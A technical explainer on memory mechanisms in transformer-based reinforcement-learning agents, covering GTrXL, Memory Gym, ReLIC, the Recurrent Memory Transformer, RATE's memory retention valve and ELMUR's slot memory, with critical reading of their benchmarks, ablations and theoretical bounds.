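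*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of truncating gradients. Its agent searches a house for objects and compresses each segment of about 256 steps into 32 summary tokens. When gradients could reach only the two preceding segments, the agent improved much less with experience than when they could reach every segment of a 4,096-step training run. The advantage of full gradients disappeared after about 16,000 steps in the same house, four times the training horizon.

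### Making transformers trainable in reinforcement learning

Unlike a language model, which trains on a fixed body of text, an agent that learns by trial and error produces its own training data, so a network that starts badly also collects uninformative experience. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, found that standard transformers in this setting often did no better than a random policy. Researchers had kept language-model training stable with careful learning-rate schedules and initial weights, but these did not seem to be enough in reinforcement learning.

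*Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced GTrXL, traced training instability to the way each layer combines its input with its result. A standard layer adds the output of attention to its input and then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the sum. It then does the same with the output of a small feed-forward network. The current observation is therefore rescaled twice per layer before it reaches the part of the network that selects the action.

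The first change was to normalise only the inputs to attention and the feed-forward network, not the main path. If both produce values near zero at the start of training, the observation passes through the whole stack nearly unchanged, so the agent's initial policy depends almost entirely on what it currently sees. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that this helps because an agent has to learn basic behaviours, such as walking, before it can make good use of memory.

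The second change replaced the sums with gates, which they borrowed from the gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each component of its hidden state to replace at each step. In the Gated Transformer-XL, or GTrXL, the same formula operates from layer to layer:

$$g(x,y)=(1-z)\odot x+z\odot\hat h,\qquad z=\sigma\left(W_z y+U_z x-b\right)$$

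Here $x$ is the input to the layer, $y$ is the output of attention or the feed-forward network, $\hat h$ is a mixture of the two, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Parisotto and colleagues initialized the bias $b$ at 2, so $z$ is about 0.12 when the other terms are near zero, and the gate passes 88% of its input unchanged. In a GRU, $x$ would be the previous hidden state, so the gate would control what the network remembers. GTrXL's gate instead controls how much each layer contributes, and the memory is still Transformer-XL's store of detached states.

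"Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning" tested GTrXL on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person 3D tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a human gets 100. The transformers had 12 layers and a memory of 512 steps, so they could use information from at most 12 × 512 = 6,144 steps back.

| Model | Mean score | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, three layers | 99.3 | 9.25 million |
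| Transformer-XL | 5.0 | 28.6 million |
| Transformer-XL, normalisation moved | 107.0 | 28.6 million |
| GTrXL, thin version | 111.5 | 22.4 million |
| GTrXL | 117.6 | 66.4 million |

MERLIN, an earlier agent with an external memory, had reached 115.2 after ten times as many training steps. Most of GTrXL's gain came from moving the normalisation. The gates added less to the score, and the full model was much larger, but the gates made training more reliable. In a separate navigation task, Parisotto and colleagues trained each model with 25 random training settings. Training diverged in 16% of runs when only the normalisation was moved and in none with the GRU-style gates.

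DMLab-30 is an imperfect test of memory because researchers later found that agents can navigate its levels by the sky. GTrXL's gates have also proved less necessary than they first seemed. In *Memory Gym*, Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023) kept the normalisation at the inputs but found that gating gave equal or worse results and took more computation.

### Memory Gym: finite and endless tasks

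Pleines and colleagues compared a Transformer-XL agent with a GRU agent on Memory Gym, a benchmark for agents' memory. Their transformer stores the input to every layer at every step. When the agent acts, each layer uses the current step as its only query and the stored inputs from a sliding window, typically 256 steps, as keys and values. Gradients do not flow back through the stored inputs. Pleines and colleagues give the maximum reach of $N$ layers with a window of $L$ steps as $N(L-1)+1$, which is 766 steps for three layers and a 256-step window.

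The benchmark has three tasks, each with a finite and an endless version:

- In Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees a series of movement commands and has to carry them out in order. The finite version has ten. In the endless version the agent sees one command and executes it, then sees a second and executes both, and so on until it makes a mistake.
- In Mystery Path, it has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and it returns to the start whenever it steps off. The finite path is 7 to 14 tiles long.
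- In Searing Spotlights, it moves through a dark arena in which it can rarely see itself, avoids the spotlights and collects coins. The finite version ends when it takes one coin to the exit.

| Test | GRU | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| All finite tasks, average progress | 83% | 56% |
| – with image reconstruction | 82% | 99% |
| Endless Mortar Mayhem, commands executed | 115 | 17 |
| Endless Mystery Path, tiles | 26 | 20 |
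| Endless Searing Spotlights, coins (both with reconstruction) | 23.9 | 6.7 |

Image reconstruction is an additional training objective that requires the network to rebuild the current image from the output of its memory, which gives it something to learn from when rewards are rare. With this objective, the transformer was the only agent to execute all ten commands in finite Mortar Mayhem. The GRU averaged between 4.2 and 6.2 commands, depending on the run. In the endless versions, the GRU always outperformed the transformer.

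In Endless Mortar Mayhem, the GRU executed 115 commands and the transformer 17, but the real gap is smaller because these counts include every repetition. An agent that completes $k$ rounds has executed $k(k+1)/2$ commands, so 115 commands correspond to 14 complete rounds and 17 to five. The GRU could therefore handle a list of about 14 commands and the transformer about five. Compared with the finite task, the GRU did much better and the transformer did worse.

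One reason for the reversal is that finite tasks limit how much memory an agent needs. Every agent learned the finite version of Mystery Path, so that task could only show which one learned faster. Another reason is that finite Mortar Mayhem is hard from the start, since it shows all ten commands before the agent can earn any reward. A transformer can look back at each command directly, whereas a GRU has to pack them all into one vector. The endless version starts with a single command. Pleines and colleagues point out that it also lets an agent infer the commands from its own earlier actions, since the agent repeats the whole list each round. This probably suits a GRU, which can refresh its hidden state as it goes.

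Too little context does not explain the transformer's early failure. At the default settings, a command takes 24 steps to execute and 4 to display. In the sixth round, the agent last executed each old command 5 × 24 + 4 = 124 steps earlier, well within a 256-step window. Pleines and colleagues also tried windows of up to 512 steps, more layers and wider networks, but none of these closed the gap. Truncation would have become a problem later, since the GRU's episodes lasted more than 3,000 steps, far beyond the transformer's reach of 766 steps.

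Training the transformer to also predict the correct next position helped more. It then executed up to 36 commands, although this training uses labels that an agent would not normally have. Adding a slower decay of the learning rate and a time signal in the query raised the best result to 47, so the original network had unused capacity. Relative positions did not notably improve the average, although one run of five reached 56. Pleines and colleagues also suspect that stale states contribute, because training keeps changing the weights while the store still contains vectors that older weights produced. They did not test this, and the reversal remains only partly explained.

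The result limits what one can conclude from the Passive T-Maze, where transformers remembered a cue for far longer than LSTMs. Those transformers had the whole episode in context and needed to remember only one bit, whereas an agent in Memory Gym must remember a growing amount of information and trains on detached states.

### ReLIC: keeping tens of thousands of steps

An agent can avoid both detached and stale states if it keeps its full history and recomputes its states from it. *ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) did this for a simulated robot that uses a head camera to find small objects in a house it has never seen. The robot searches for one object after another in the same house, for up to 500 steps each, so remembering earlier searches should make later ones easier.

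While acting, ReLIC's network attends to its entire history so far through a key-value cache. Standard training would wait for a complete history before each update, and Elawady and colleagues estimate that this would take about 6 billion steps of experience at a history length of 64,000. ReLIC instead updates every 256 steps. Each partial update reruns the network on the entire history so far but computes the loss only on the newest 256 steps. At the end of the history, a full update covers all of it.

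The amount of recomputation grows quickly with the length of the history. Over 4,096 steps, the 16 updates process 256 × (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 34,816 steps, about 8.5 times the length of the history. At 64,000 steps the factor is about 125. The cache would need a modest amount of memory, about 0.5 GB for 64,000 steps with four layers, a width of 256 and four bytes per number.

Long histories of camera images cause another difficulty, because consecutive images are nearly identical and most are useless for the current decision. The softmax still makes each attention head's weights over these images sum to one. ReLIC adds a learned key and value to each layer, which lets a head put its weight there when nothing in the history is relevant. In a smaller set of houses, the agent reached 90% success after 200 million training steps with this addition and less than 40% without it.

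In the main test, ReLIC trained on histories of 4,096 steps, and its success rate rose from 23% on the first object to 43% after 15 searches. A Transformer-XL agent and a recurrent agent both stayed near 10%, while a transformer that remembered only the current search scored roughly 20%. The Transformer-XL agent could reach back only 4 × 256 = 1,024 steps, enough for about two full-length searches, and training became unstable when Elawady and colleagues lengthened its memory to 1,024 steps per layer. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a Transformer-XL with a longer reach would also have failed.

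ReLIC's best version passed 55% after 80 searches, in histories of 32,000 steps, eight times its training horizon. Its billion steps of training took 12 days on four Nvidia A40 graphics cards. Elawady and colleagues trained another version directly on 64,000-step histories, and it continued to improve over 175 searches.

Gupta and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on a new set of object layouts and found a shorter useful range. Their full-history agent improved for about 10,000 steps and then got worse. When they limited its cache to the most recent 6,000 steps, to mimic a robot with a fixed amount of memory, its performance fell sharply as soon as the cache began to drop old steps.

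## RATE: memory tokens passed from segment to segment

Transformer-XL keeps every hidden state for a fixed time, and its stop-gradient prevents the network from learning which states were worth keeping. The Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) instead passes only a few extra vectors from one segment to the next, and gradients can flow back through them, so the network can learn what to keep. The Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory (RATE), which Cherepanov and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, applies this design to offline reinforcement learning and adds a component meant to protect the memory as it passes through many segments.

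The extra vectors are memory tokens, which go through the transformer and take part in attention with the ordinary tokens but don't stand for any word or observation. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) traces them to the Memory Transformer of 2020, where they served as a scratchpad for a single input.

### Why each segment needs two copies

With a causal mask, the position of a memory token decides what it can do. At the front of a segment, every later token can read it, but it cannot collect anything from them. At the end, it can attend to the whole segment, but no token in the segment can read it. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, therefore put the same memory $M_\tau$ in both places:

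$$\left[H^{\text{read}}_\tau\circ H_\tau\circ H^{\text{write}}_\tau\right]=\mathrm{Transformer}\left(\left[M_\tau\circ X_\tau\circ M_\tau\right]\right),\qquad M_{\tau+1}=H^{\text{write}}_\tau$$

Here $X_\tau$ holds the ordinary tokens of segment $\tau$, which attend to the front copy of the memory. The back copy attends to the ordinary tokens and the front copy, and its output becomes the memory at both the front and back of the next segment.

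RMT with ten memory tokens stores only ten vectors, whereas a 16-layer Transformer-XL that caches ten tokens stores 160, one per token and layer. The number of layers also does not limit how far RMT can carry a cue, because the memory passes through all the layers again in every segment.

RMT performed much better when gradients flowed back through the memory to earlier segments during training. Bulatov and colleagues trained language models on Wikipedia text in segments of 50 words and measured perplexity, where lower is better. RMT with ten memory tokens scored 30.7 when no gradient crossed a segment boundary, worse than a Transformer-XL with a memory of ten (29.0). It scored 28.0 with gradients through one earlier segment and 26.3 with gradients through four, the latter slightly better than a Transformer-XL with a memory of 50. But they report instability and memory overflows when they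 combined larger memories with longer backward passes.

The models also had to reproduce a sequence of characters twice. When the 360 tokens of source and copies were split into nine segments, RMT still solved the task perfectly, while Transformer-XL did no better than a model without memory. But with 60 memory tokens, RMT's accuracy began to decline once the total length passed 720 tokens.

The attention maps from these tasks show the network writing information from the segment into the memory tokens and reading it back later. They also show it copying from the memory tokens at the start of a segment to those at the end, mostly when there were many segments. An agent in a long corridor depends on this copying, because it keeps a fact from an earlier segment only if the network passes that fact on to the next one.

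### One segment of RATE

Cherepanov and colleagues apply this scheme to the Decision Transformer's sequence of returns-to-go, observations and actions. For the T-Maze, one of their configurations used segments of $K=50$ steps, $m=10$ memory tokens and vectors of width 64. RATE then processes a segment as follows:

1. It encodes the 50 steps as 150 tokens.
2. It places the ten memory tokens $M_n$ before them and the same ten after them, which makes 170 tokens. For the first segment, the memory starts as random numbers from a normal distribution.
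3. The transformer predicts the 50 actions. The output at the last ten positions is a proposed new memory, $\tilde M_{n+1}$.
4. The Memory Retention Valve combines $M_n$ and $\tilde M_{n+1}$ into the memory $M_{n+1}$ for the next segment.

The memory stays at 640 numbers however long the episode gets. The memory tokens raise the comparisons per head and layer from 22,500 to 28,900. The memory updates only at the end of a segment, so until then the agent has only the old memory and whatever the segment contains so far, which Cherepanov and colleagues name as a limitation.

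RATE can also cache hidden states from earlier segments, as Transformer-XL does. Cached states and memory tokens have different strengths. On Minigrid-Memory, after training on 31×31 grids, Transformer-XL did best on grids up to that size and worst on larger ones, up to 91×91, while RMT did the reverse. RATE, which uses both kinds of memory, came close to the better model in each range.

Cherepanov and colleagues turned off cached states in the T-Maze because they found that caching prevented the agent from remembering the cue. One likely reason is that in short training episodes the cue is still in the cache when the agent has to turn, so the network can learn to fetch it from there without storing it in the memory tokens. In a longer maze, the cache no longer contains the cue.

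### Leakage and the valve

In a 900-step T-Maze with segments of 30 steps, the cue enters the memory in segment 1 and the agent needs it in segment 30. The 28 segments in between contain only corridor, but the network still rewrites its memory after each one, and any error in copying the cue carries into the next update. If each update kept 99% of the cue's signal, about 75% would remain after 28 segments, and if it kept 95%, about 24% would remain. Cherepanov and colleagues call this gradual loss "leakage". Training on a few segments does little to expose it, because a cue that fades by a few percent per segment is still easy to read after four or five.

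The valve is a cross-attention layer, in which the queries come from one set of vectors and the keys and values from another. For each head $h$, and leaving out the usual scaling of the scores, it computes

$$A_h=\mathrm{softmax}\left(M_nW_Q^h\left(\tilde M_{n+1}W_K^h\right)^{\top}\right)\tilde M_{n+1}W_V^h$$

It then joins the outputs of all heads and multiplies them by another learned matrix to get $M_{n+1}$. The old memory supplies the queries, so each old vector determines which of the proposed new vectors will replace it. If an old vector and one of the new vectors both hold the cue, the query can select that new vector over those the corridor has altered.

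But the values come only from the proposed memory, so the valve can only choose among vectors that have already passed through the transformer. It cannot copy the old memory directly or recover a cue that the transformer's output has lost.

### What the preservation theorem guarantees

Cherepanov and colleagues support the valve with a theorem, according to which one update preserves at least this fraction of the old memory:

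$$1-\sqrt{2\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{m}\right)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of memory tokens, and $\alpha$ (at most 1) measures how closely an old memory vector agrees with the best-matching new one.

To derive a bound of this form, suppose that the old and new vectors have length one, that one of the new vectors has a dot product of at least $\alpha$ with the old vector, and that none of the others has a negative dot product with it. The largest of $m$ softmax weights is at least $1/m$. If that weight falls on the well-aligned vector, the dot product between the old vector and the valve's output is at least $\alpha/m$. The squared distance between them is then at most $2-2\alpha/m$, and subtracting the distance from one gives the formula.

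With perfect alignment, the bound is 1 for a single memory token, so the memory survives intact. It falls to $1-\sqrt{1}=0$ for two tokens and is negative for more, at about −0.26 for five and −0.34 for ten. A bound of zero or below guarantees nothing, because the amount of memory preserved can never be negative. Cherepanov and colleagues used between 5 and 30 memory tokens in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any memory was preserved in them.

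It also assumes that the well-aligned vector gets the largest weight, which is much of what we would want to find out about the valve. The softmax compares vectors after multiplying them by the learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the vector that agrees best with the old memory may not get the highest score.

A more useful bound would replace $1/m$ with the actual weight $w$ on the well-aligned vector. It would be positive whenever $\alpha w$ exceeds one half, which is possible with any number of tokens if the attention is sharp. One could measure $\alpha$ and $w$ in a trained agent. Errors can still add up over many updates. With $\alpha w=0.99$, one update can move a vector by up to 0.14, so the guarantee would no longer hold after eight updates, far fewer than the 29 in a 900-step maze.

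The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that RATE's memory lasts, and the case for the valve rests on experiments.

### Removing and replacing the valve

The main experiment is an ablation, a test that removes or replaces one part of a system. Cherepanov and colleagues trained RATE on T-Maze episodes of up to 150 steps, in five segments of 30, and tested it on corridors of up to 900 steps. They tried five versions of the valve and one agent without a valve. The table gives success rates, with chance at 0.50.

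| How the memory is updated | 150 steps (5 segments) | 360 steps (12) | 600 steps (20) | 900 steps (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve as above, queries from old memory | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No valve | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Gate in the style of GTrXL | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| GRU | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| LSTM | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Valve with queries from new memory | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

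Without a valve, the agent learned the task perfectly at the training length but lost most of its advantage over chance by 360 steps. At 900 steps, success was 0.90 with the valve and 0.61 without it, with standard errors of about 0.07 over four training runs, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. Most of the decline without the valve comes between 5 and 12 segments, and success then stays nearly level. The average would look much like this if some training runs produced a memory that lasts and others produced one that soon fails.

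The version in the last row reverses the roles, so that the values come from the old memory, and it never learned the task. It can only recombine old vectors, and the first ones are random numbers, so information from a segment can enter only through the attention weights.

A GRU surprisingly did worse than no valve at 900 steps, although gates of this kind are designed to hold information. The formula for the GTrXL-style gate may explain why. In the paper's version, the sigmoid $\sigma$ that keeps GTrXL's gates between 0 and 1 is applied to the gate's entire output, so even a fully closed gate would change the memory. With the gate closed, values of −3 and 3 would become 0.65 and 0.66 after four segments, leaving almost no difference between them. If the code follows the formula, we can learn little about gating in general from this row of the table.

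The T-Maze also favours any mechanism that resists change, because the cue never becomes outdated. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for testing mainly this kind of retention.

### RMT without a valve over two million tokens

Leakage does not seem inevitable, even without a valve. In *Beyond Attention*, Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues (2024) added ten memory tokens to BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it to answer questions about facts hidden in unrelated text. BERT has no causal mask, so one copy of the memory can both read and write. Training started with one segment of 512 tokens and added another each time the model mastered the current length, up to seven segments. At test time, the model retrieved facts with high accuracy from inputs of up to 4,096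 segments, about two million tokens.

The attention maps show the model writing a fact to memory when it appears and leaving the memory unchanged in segments without one, so ordinary transformer layers can learn to preserve a memory. Only models trained on five or more segments worked almost perfectly on inputs twice as long as those they were trained on.

RATE without its valve also trained on five segments, and it lost information. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. BERT was much larger, was already trained on text, and answered one question at the end, whereas RATE had to predict an action at every step, nearly always while moving along a corridor. The curriculum that Cherepanov and colleagues tried in the T-Maze slightly lowered RATE's success in long corridors. The valve may be a remedy for small networks trained from scratch rather than something recurrent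 memory needs in general.

### Corridors of up to 9,600 steps

For the longest tests, Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents on seven episode lengths between 9 and 900 steps and ran them in episodes of up to 9,600 steps. RATE always had three segments in training, so each was a third of the training length.

Corridor length is therefore a poor measure of how much a maze tests the memory. An agent trained on 900-step episodes has 300-step segments, so it covers a 9,600-step maze in 32 segments. An agent with 30-step segments, trained on 90-step episodes, makes about as many updates in a 900-step maze, where it succeeded 90% of the time. It would need 320 segments for 9,600 steps. A claim that an agent remembers for thousands of steps should come with the number of memory updates.

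### Memory Maze and POPGym

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) introduced Memory Maze, a task that requires an agent to remember more than one bit. The agent walks through a randomly generated 3D maze containing coloured objects. The border of its view shows which colour to find next, and each correct find earns one point and changes the colour. An agent that remembers the layout can go straight to an object it has already passed.

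Cherepanov and colleagues trained on 5,000 recorded episodes in the smallest maze, 9×9, in which the recorded agent averaged only 4.7 points.

| Agent | Mean score, 9×9 maze | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 6.83 | 0.51 |
| Transformer-XL | 7.12 | 0.24 |
| RMT | 7.27 | 0.21 |
| RATE | 7.64 | 0.41 |

RATE leads the Decision Transformer by 0.81 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.65. With three training runs per model, this is weak evidence of any advantage. It provides no evidence that the valve helps, because RATE's settings for this maze gave the valve zero attention heads.

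All four scores are also low for the task. In the 2022 paper, a version of the agent Dreamer that learned by trial and error scored 33.9 in the same maze. It was also trained to predict where the objects were. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) reports that R2I, an agent that learns a predictive model of its surroundings, outperformed a human player in the three smaller mazes after 400 million steps. The human record of 67.7 in the largest maze, 15×15, remains unbeaten, although *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised R2I's score there from 42.0 to 54.1 by continuing to train its model during the episode. These agents gathered their own experience, so the comparison is not a fair test of RATE's architecture, but it does show how little of the task an agent learns from weak recordings cut into 90-step pieces.

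*POPGym* (2023) presents a broader collection of small, fast, partially observable environments, each with at least three difficulty levels. Some are memory puzzles, such as matching pairs of cards or repeating the first observation. Others are control problems with missing information, such as balancing a pole without seeing its speed. Cherepanov and colleagues trained on recorded episodes from 48 tasks, each scored between −1 and 1, and summed the scores.

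RATE's total was 9.5, against 5.8 for the Decision Transformer. An LSTM trained only to imitate the recorded actions reached 9.0, so a much older kind of memory can close most of that gap. The recordings averaged 16.5.

RATE's advantage over the Decision Transformer in the total score comes entirely from the 33 memory puzzles. RATE, the LSTM and the Decision Transformer all scored about 9 on the 15 control tasks. On the puzzles, RATE scored only about 0.5, the LSTM −0.2 and the Decision Transformer −3.5, while the recordings averaged 3.7. RATE still solved few of the puzzles. It scored 1.00 and 0.99 in the easy and hard versions of Repeat First, but only 0.10 in the medium version, below the Decision Transformer's 0.42. In Battleship it did worse than random play at every level.

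POPGym is also a weak test of leakage, because RATE divided each episode into three segments in both training and testing, so the memory had to last through only two updates. Truncation probably doesn't explain the Decision Transformer's low score. Cherepanov and colleagues generally gave it a window as long as RATE's effective context, which here would be the whole episode. If so, the memory tokens helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the network a place to collect the information it needs.

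RATE also outscored the Decision Transformer in Atari games where long memory should hardly matter, with 111 against 77 in Breakout and 12,487 against 2,216 in Qbert. A higher score therefore does not by itself show that an agent with memory tokens remembers anything.

### What the memory tokens hold

Cherepanov and colleagues got more direct evidence by taking a RATE agent trained on the T-Maze and replacing its memory tokens with random vectors while it acted. The agent still walked to the junction but then always turned the same way, so its success fell to 50%. The memory tokens held the cue, while the skill of walking and turning was in the weights.

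RATE scored 41.5 in ViZDoom-Two-Colors, well above the Decision Transformer. Noise in the cached states hurt performance more than noise in the memory tokens, probably because recent states hint at the right colour. The higher score therefore comes partly from the cache, so it is weaker evidence of how long a memory token can keep a fact.

In a finer test, Cherepanov and colleagues mixed the memory tokens with a growing share of noise. The agent got worse in episodes with a green pillar as the noise rose to half the mixture, and in episodes with a red pillar only after that. They infer that the tokens mainly store information about red pillars, which would offset the recorded agent's slight tendency to collect green objects. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because damaging information about red pillars should hurt performance in the red episodes first.

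The capacity of the memory tokens is also unknown. Cherepanov and colleagues say they have not studied it, and the T-Maze requires the memory's 640 numbers to store only one bit.

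## ELMUR: a bank of memory slots in every layer

RATE rewrites all its memory tokens after every segment, so a cue from the start of a long corridor has to survive dozens of rewrites. *ELMUR* (External Layer Memory with Update/Rewrite; Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) avoids most of this rewriting with an external memory bank, a store outside the context window that the model reads from and writes to. Every transformer layer has its own bank of $M$ slots, each holding one vector and a timestamp of its last write. After each segment, a layer changes only one of its slots, and the others keep their contents exactly.

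### The token track and the memory track

ELMUR learns offline by imitating recorded episodes, which the program cuts into segments of $L$ steps. In the memory experiments it normally receives only observations, so a step takes one token instead of the Decision Transformer's three. For each segment, a layer does the following:

1. The tokens attend to earlier tokens of the same segment through ordinary causal self-attention.
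2. The tokens read the bank through cross-attention, with queries from the tokens and keys and values from the slots.
3. A feed-forward network processes the result and passes it to the next layer. After the last layer, the model predicts the actions.
4. The slots then attend to the tokens, with queries from the slots and keys and values from the tokens. Another feed-forward network turns the result into a proposed new vector for every slot.
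5. An update rule picks one slot and writes its proposed vector there.

Cherepanov and colleagues call steps 1 to 3 the token track and steps 4 and 5 the memory track. Leaving out the feed-forward networks, reading and writing are

$$h_{\text{read}}=\mathrm{Norm}\big(h+\mathrm{Attn}(Q=h;\,K,V=m)\big),\qquad \tilde m=\mathrm{Norm}\big(m+\mathrm{Attn}(Q=m;\,K,V=h')\big)$$

where $m$ stands for the slots, $h$ for the tokens after self-attention and $h'$ for the tokens at the end of the token track. The proposal $\tilde m$ starts from the old slot and adds information from the tokens to it, which becomes important in long corridors.

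A slot's timestamp $p$ helps the model tell old contents from recent ones. When a token from step $t$ reads a slot, the attention score is the usual scaled dot product plus a learned number that depends on the age $t-p$. Each attention head has its own table of these numbers, so one head can favour recent slots and another old ones. All ages beyond a maximum share one entry. Writing uses the same table with the sign of the age reversed.

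### Filling the slots and then blending

The slots start as random vectors marked as empty. As long as a layer has an empty slot, the update rule replaces the contents of the first one with the proposed vector. Once every slot is full, the rule picks the one with the oldest timestamp and blends the proposal into it:

$$m_j^{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\tilde m_j+(1-\lambda)\,m_j$$

The designer sets the blending factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With two slots and $\lambda=0.05$, and with $c_i$ for the vector proposed after segment $i$, the bank develops like this:

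| After segment | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $c_1$ | empty |
| 2 | $c_1$ | $c_2$ |
| 3 | $0.95\,c_1+0.05\,c_3$ | $c_2$ |
| 4 | $0.95\,c_1+0.05\,c_3$ | $0.95\,c_2+0.05\,c_4$ |
| 5 | $0.9025\,c_1+0.0475\,c_3+0.05\,c_5$ | $0.95\,c_2+0.05\,c_4$ |

Cherepanov and colleagues call this a least-recently-used (LRU) rule, after a common way of managing computer caches. In most caches, reading an item counts as using it, but in ELMUR only a write updates a slot's timestamp. A slot that the agent reads at every step is therefore still blended when its turn comes, and the slots are written in a fixed rotation. The network influences what goes into a slot but not which slot is written.

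### The half-life of a slot

Suppose a slot holds $c_0$ when it first comes up for blending. After one blend, $c_0$ has a weight of $1-\lambda$, and after two, $(1-\lambda)^2$. After $k$ blends the slot contains

$$(1-\lambda)^k c_0+\sum_{u=1}^{k}\lambda(1-\lambda)^{k-u}c_u$$

The weights always add up to one. The weight of $c_0$ reaches one half when $(1-\lambda)^k=\tfrac12$, so $k=\ln 2/(-\ln(1-\lambda))$. A layer writes one slot per segment, so each of its $M$ slots gets a write every $M$ segments, or $M\cdot L$ steps. The half-life in steps is therefore

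$$H_{0.5}=M\,L\,\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\lambda)}$$

With 8 slots, segments of 10 steps and $\lambda=0.1$, ELMUR writes to each slot every 80 steps. The weight of a slot's existing content halves after $0.693/0.105\approx6.58$ blends, or about 526 steps. Because the weight changes only at each blend, it is 0.53 after the sixth and 0.48 after the seventh, at about 560 steps. It drops below 1% after about 3,500 steps.

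The half-life is proportional to the number of slots and the segment length, and it grows as $\lambda$ shrinks. But once the bank is full, a small $\lambda$ also makes it hard to store new information. In the same example, a new vector enters a full slot with a weight of only 0.1, and the slot's first contents outweigh the newest vector until the 22nd blend, about 1,760 steps later.

Cherepanov and colleagues also prove that the vectors in the slots cannot grow without limit. If every starting vector and every proposed vector has length at most $C$, so does any blend of them. This rules out numerical blow-up over long episodes, but a slot can still lose the cue.

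### What training can reach

ELMUR detaches its memory between segments, as Transformer-XL does, but detaching restricts ELMUR less because the network doesn't have to copy a cue forward through each segment. If the network writes the cue into a slot in segment 1, the slot still holds the same vector in segment 3, and the loss in segment 3 can train the network to read it.

However, no gradient from the loss reaches the weights that write to memory. A proposed vector affects only later segments, and the stop-gradient blocks the gradients from their losses. If the code detaches the memory where the published equations do, training on the actions leaves the writing weights at their random initial values, and the network learns to read whatever they store. That may be enough for a simple cue, since a random mixture of a segment's hidden states will usually contain a trace of it. But the network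 isn't trained to choose what to store.

### A million steps with two slots

In the longest test, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ELMUR on the T-Maze with a window of 10 steps and three segments, then ran it in corridors of up to one million steps. It succeeded in 100% of episodes at every length. According to the *ELMUR* (2025) project page, ordinary sequence models got rapidly worse once the corridor was longer than their window. In another experiment, agents trained on seven lengths between 9 and 900 steps and were tested on eleven lengths between 9 and 9,600. All 77 combinations of training and test length gave a success rate of 1.00.

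The half-life formula would not have predicted this. The appendix lists $\lambda=0.05$ and two slots per layer for the T-Maze, which gives a half-life of 2 × 10 × 13.5 ≈ 270 steps. A million steps make 100,000 segments, so each slot is blended about 50,000 times. The direct weight of the original vector then falls to $0.95^{50{,}000}$, or about $10^{-1114}$, which a computer would round to zero.

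An unofficial copy of the instructions for the *ELMUR* code instead gives $\lambda=0.79$ for the same experiment, which would make the half-life about nine steps, less than one window. So with either setting, the agent must carry the cue to the junction in some way that the formula leaves out.

The cue probably survives through the proposed vector. The formula treats each proposal as new material, but the network computes it from the slot's old contents, so a proposal can contain the cue again. The tokens have also just read the bank, so they can carry the cue back into it. The forgetting law is correct for the direct weight of the old vector, but it gives little indication of how long its information lasts. Cherepanov and colleagues call their horizon a conservative lower bound and note that the effective one is often much longer.

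This would also explain why success doesn't decline with length. Every corridor segment looks almost the same, so the bank may settle into one of two stable states, one for each cue, and stay there. The timestamps also help. Each blend resets the slot's timestamp to the current time, so in this setup no timestamp is ever more than 20 steps old. Reading the bank at step one million is therefore much like reading it at step 30, and an agent that gets through the first few hundred segments would have no particular reason to fail later.

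Training probably contributed little to this stability. With three segments and two slots, the first two segments fill the bank and the third reads it, so no training step reads a blended slot, and $\lambda$ has no effect until the agent enters a longer corridor. The copied instructions also keep the version of the network with the best success rate at 9,600 steps. If the published runs did the same, they selected for lasting memory even though the training episodes didn't require it.

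Setting $\lambda=0$ would make the T-Maze trivial, because once the slots were full, the agent would keep the contents of its first $M$ segments forever. It could not store anything that happened later, yet it could still get a perfect score in this maze. The Endless T-Maze, where each new cue replaces the last, tests for this weakness.

### Slots against segments

Of the remaining design choices, the number of slots matters most. Cherepanov and colleagues tested these choices on RememberColor3, a simulated robot task in which the agent sees a coloured cube and later has to pick the cube of the same colour from three. They varied one setting at a time and ran 20 episodes for each of three training runs.

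| Version of ELMUR | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary feed-forward network instead of a mixture of experts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No time bias | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| One bank shared by all layers | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| No LRU rule | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| No LRU rule and no time bias | 0.22 | 0.11 |

(A mixture of experts is a set of small feed-forward networks, of which each token uses only a few.)

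Sharing one bank among the layers cut success by more than half. This is likely because layers represent the same observation differently, so one layer cannot easily use what another has written. Removing only the time bias made little difference. Removing the LRU rule mattered more, but the standard error of 0.22 suggests that results varied widely between runs. These estimates are rough because they come from 60 episodes in total.

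The agent succeeded almost every time when it had at least as many slots as segments, but its success rate dropped sharply when it had fewer. With enough slots, each segment gets its own and no blending takes place, so nothing overwrites the cue. When the agent had too few slots, blending factors of about 0.4 to 0.6 made it unstable.

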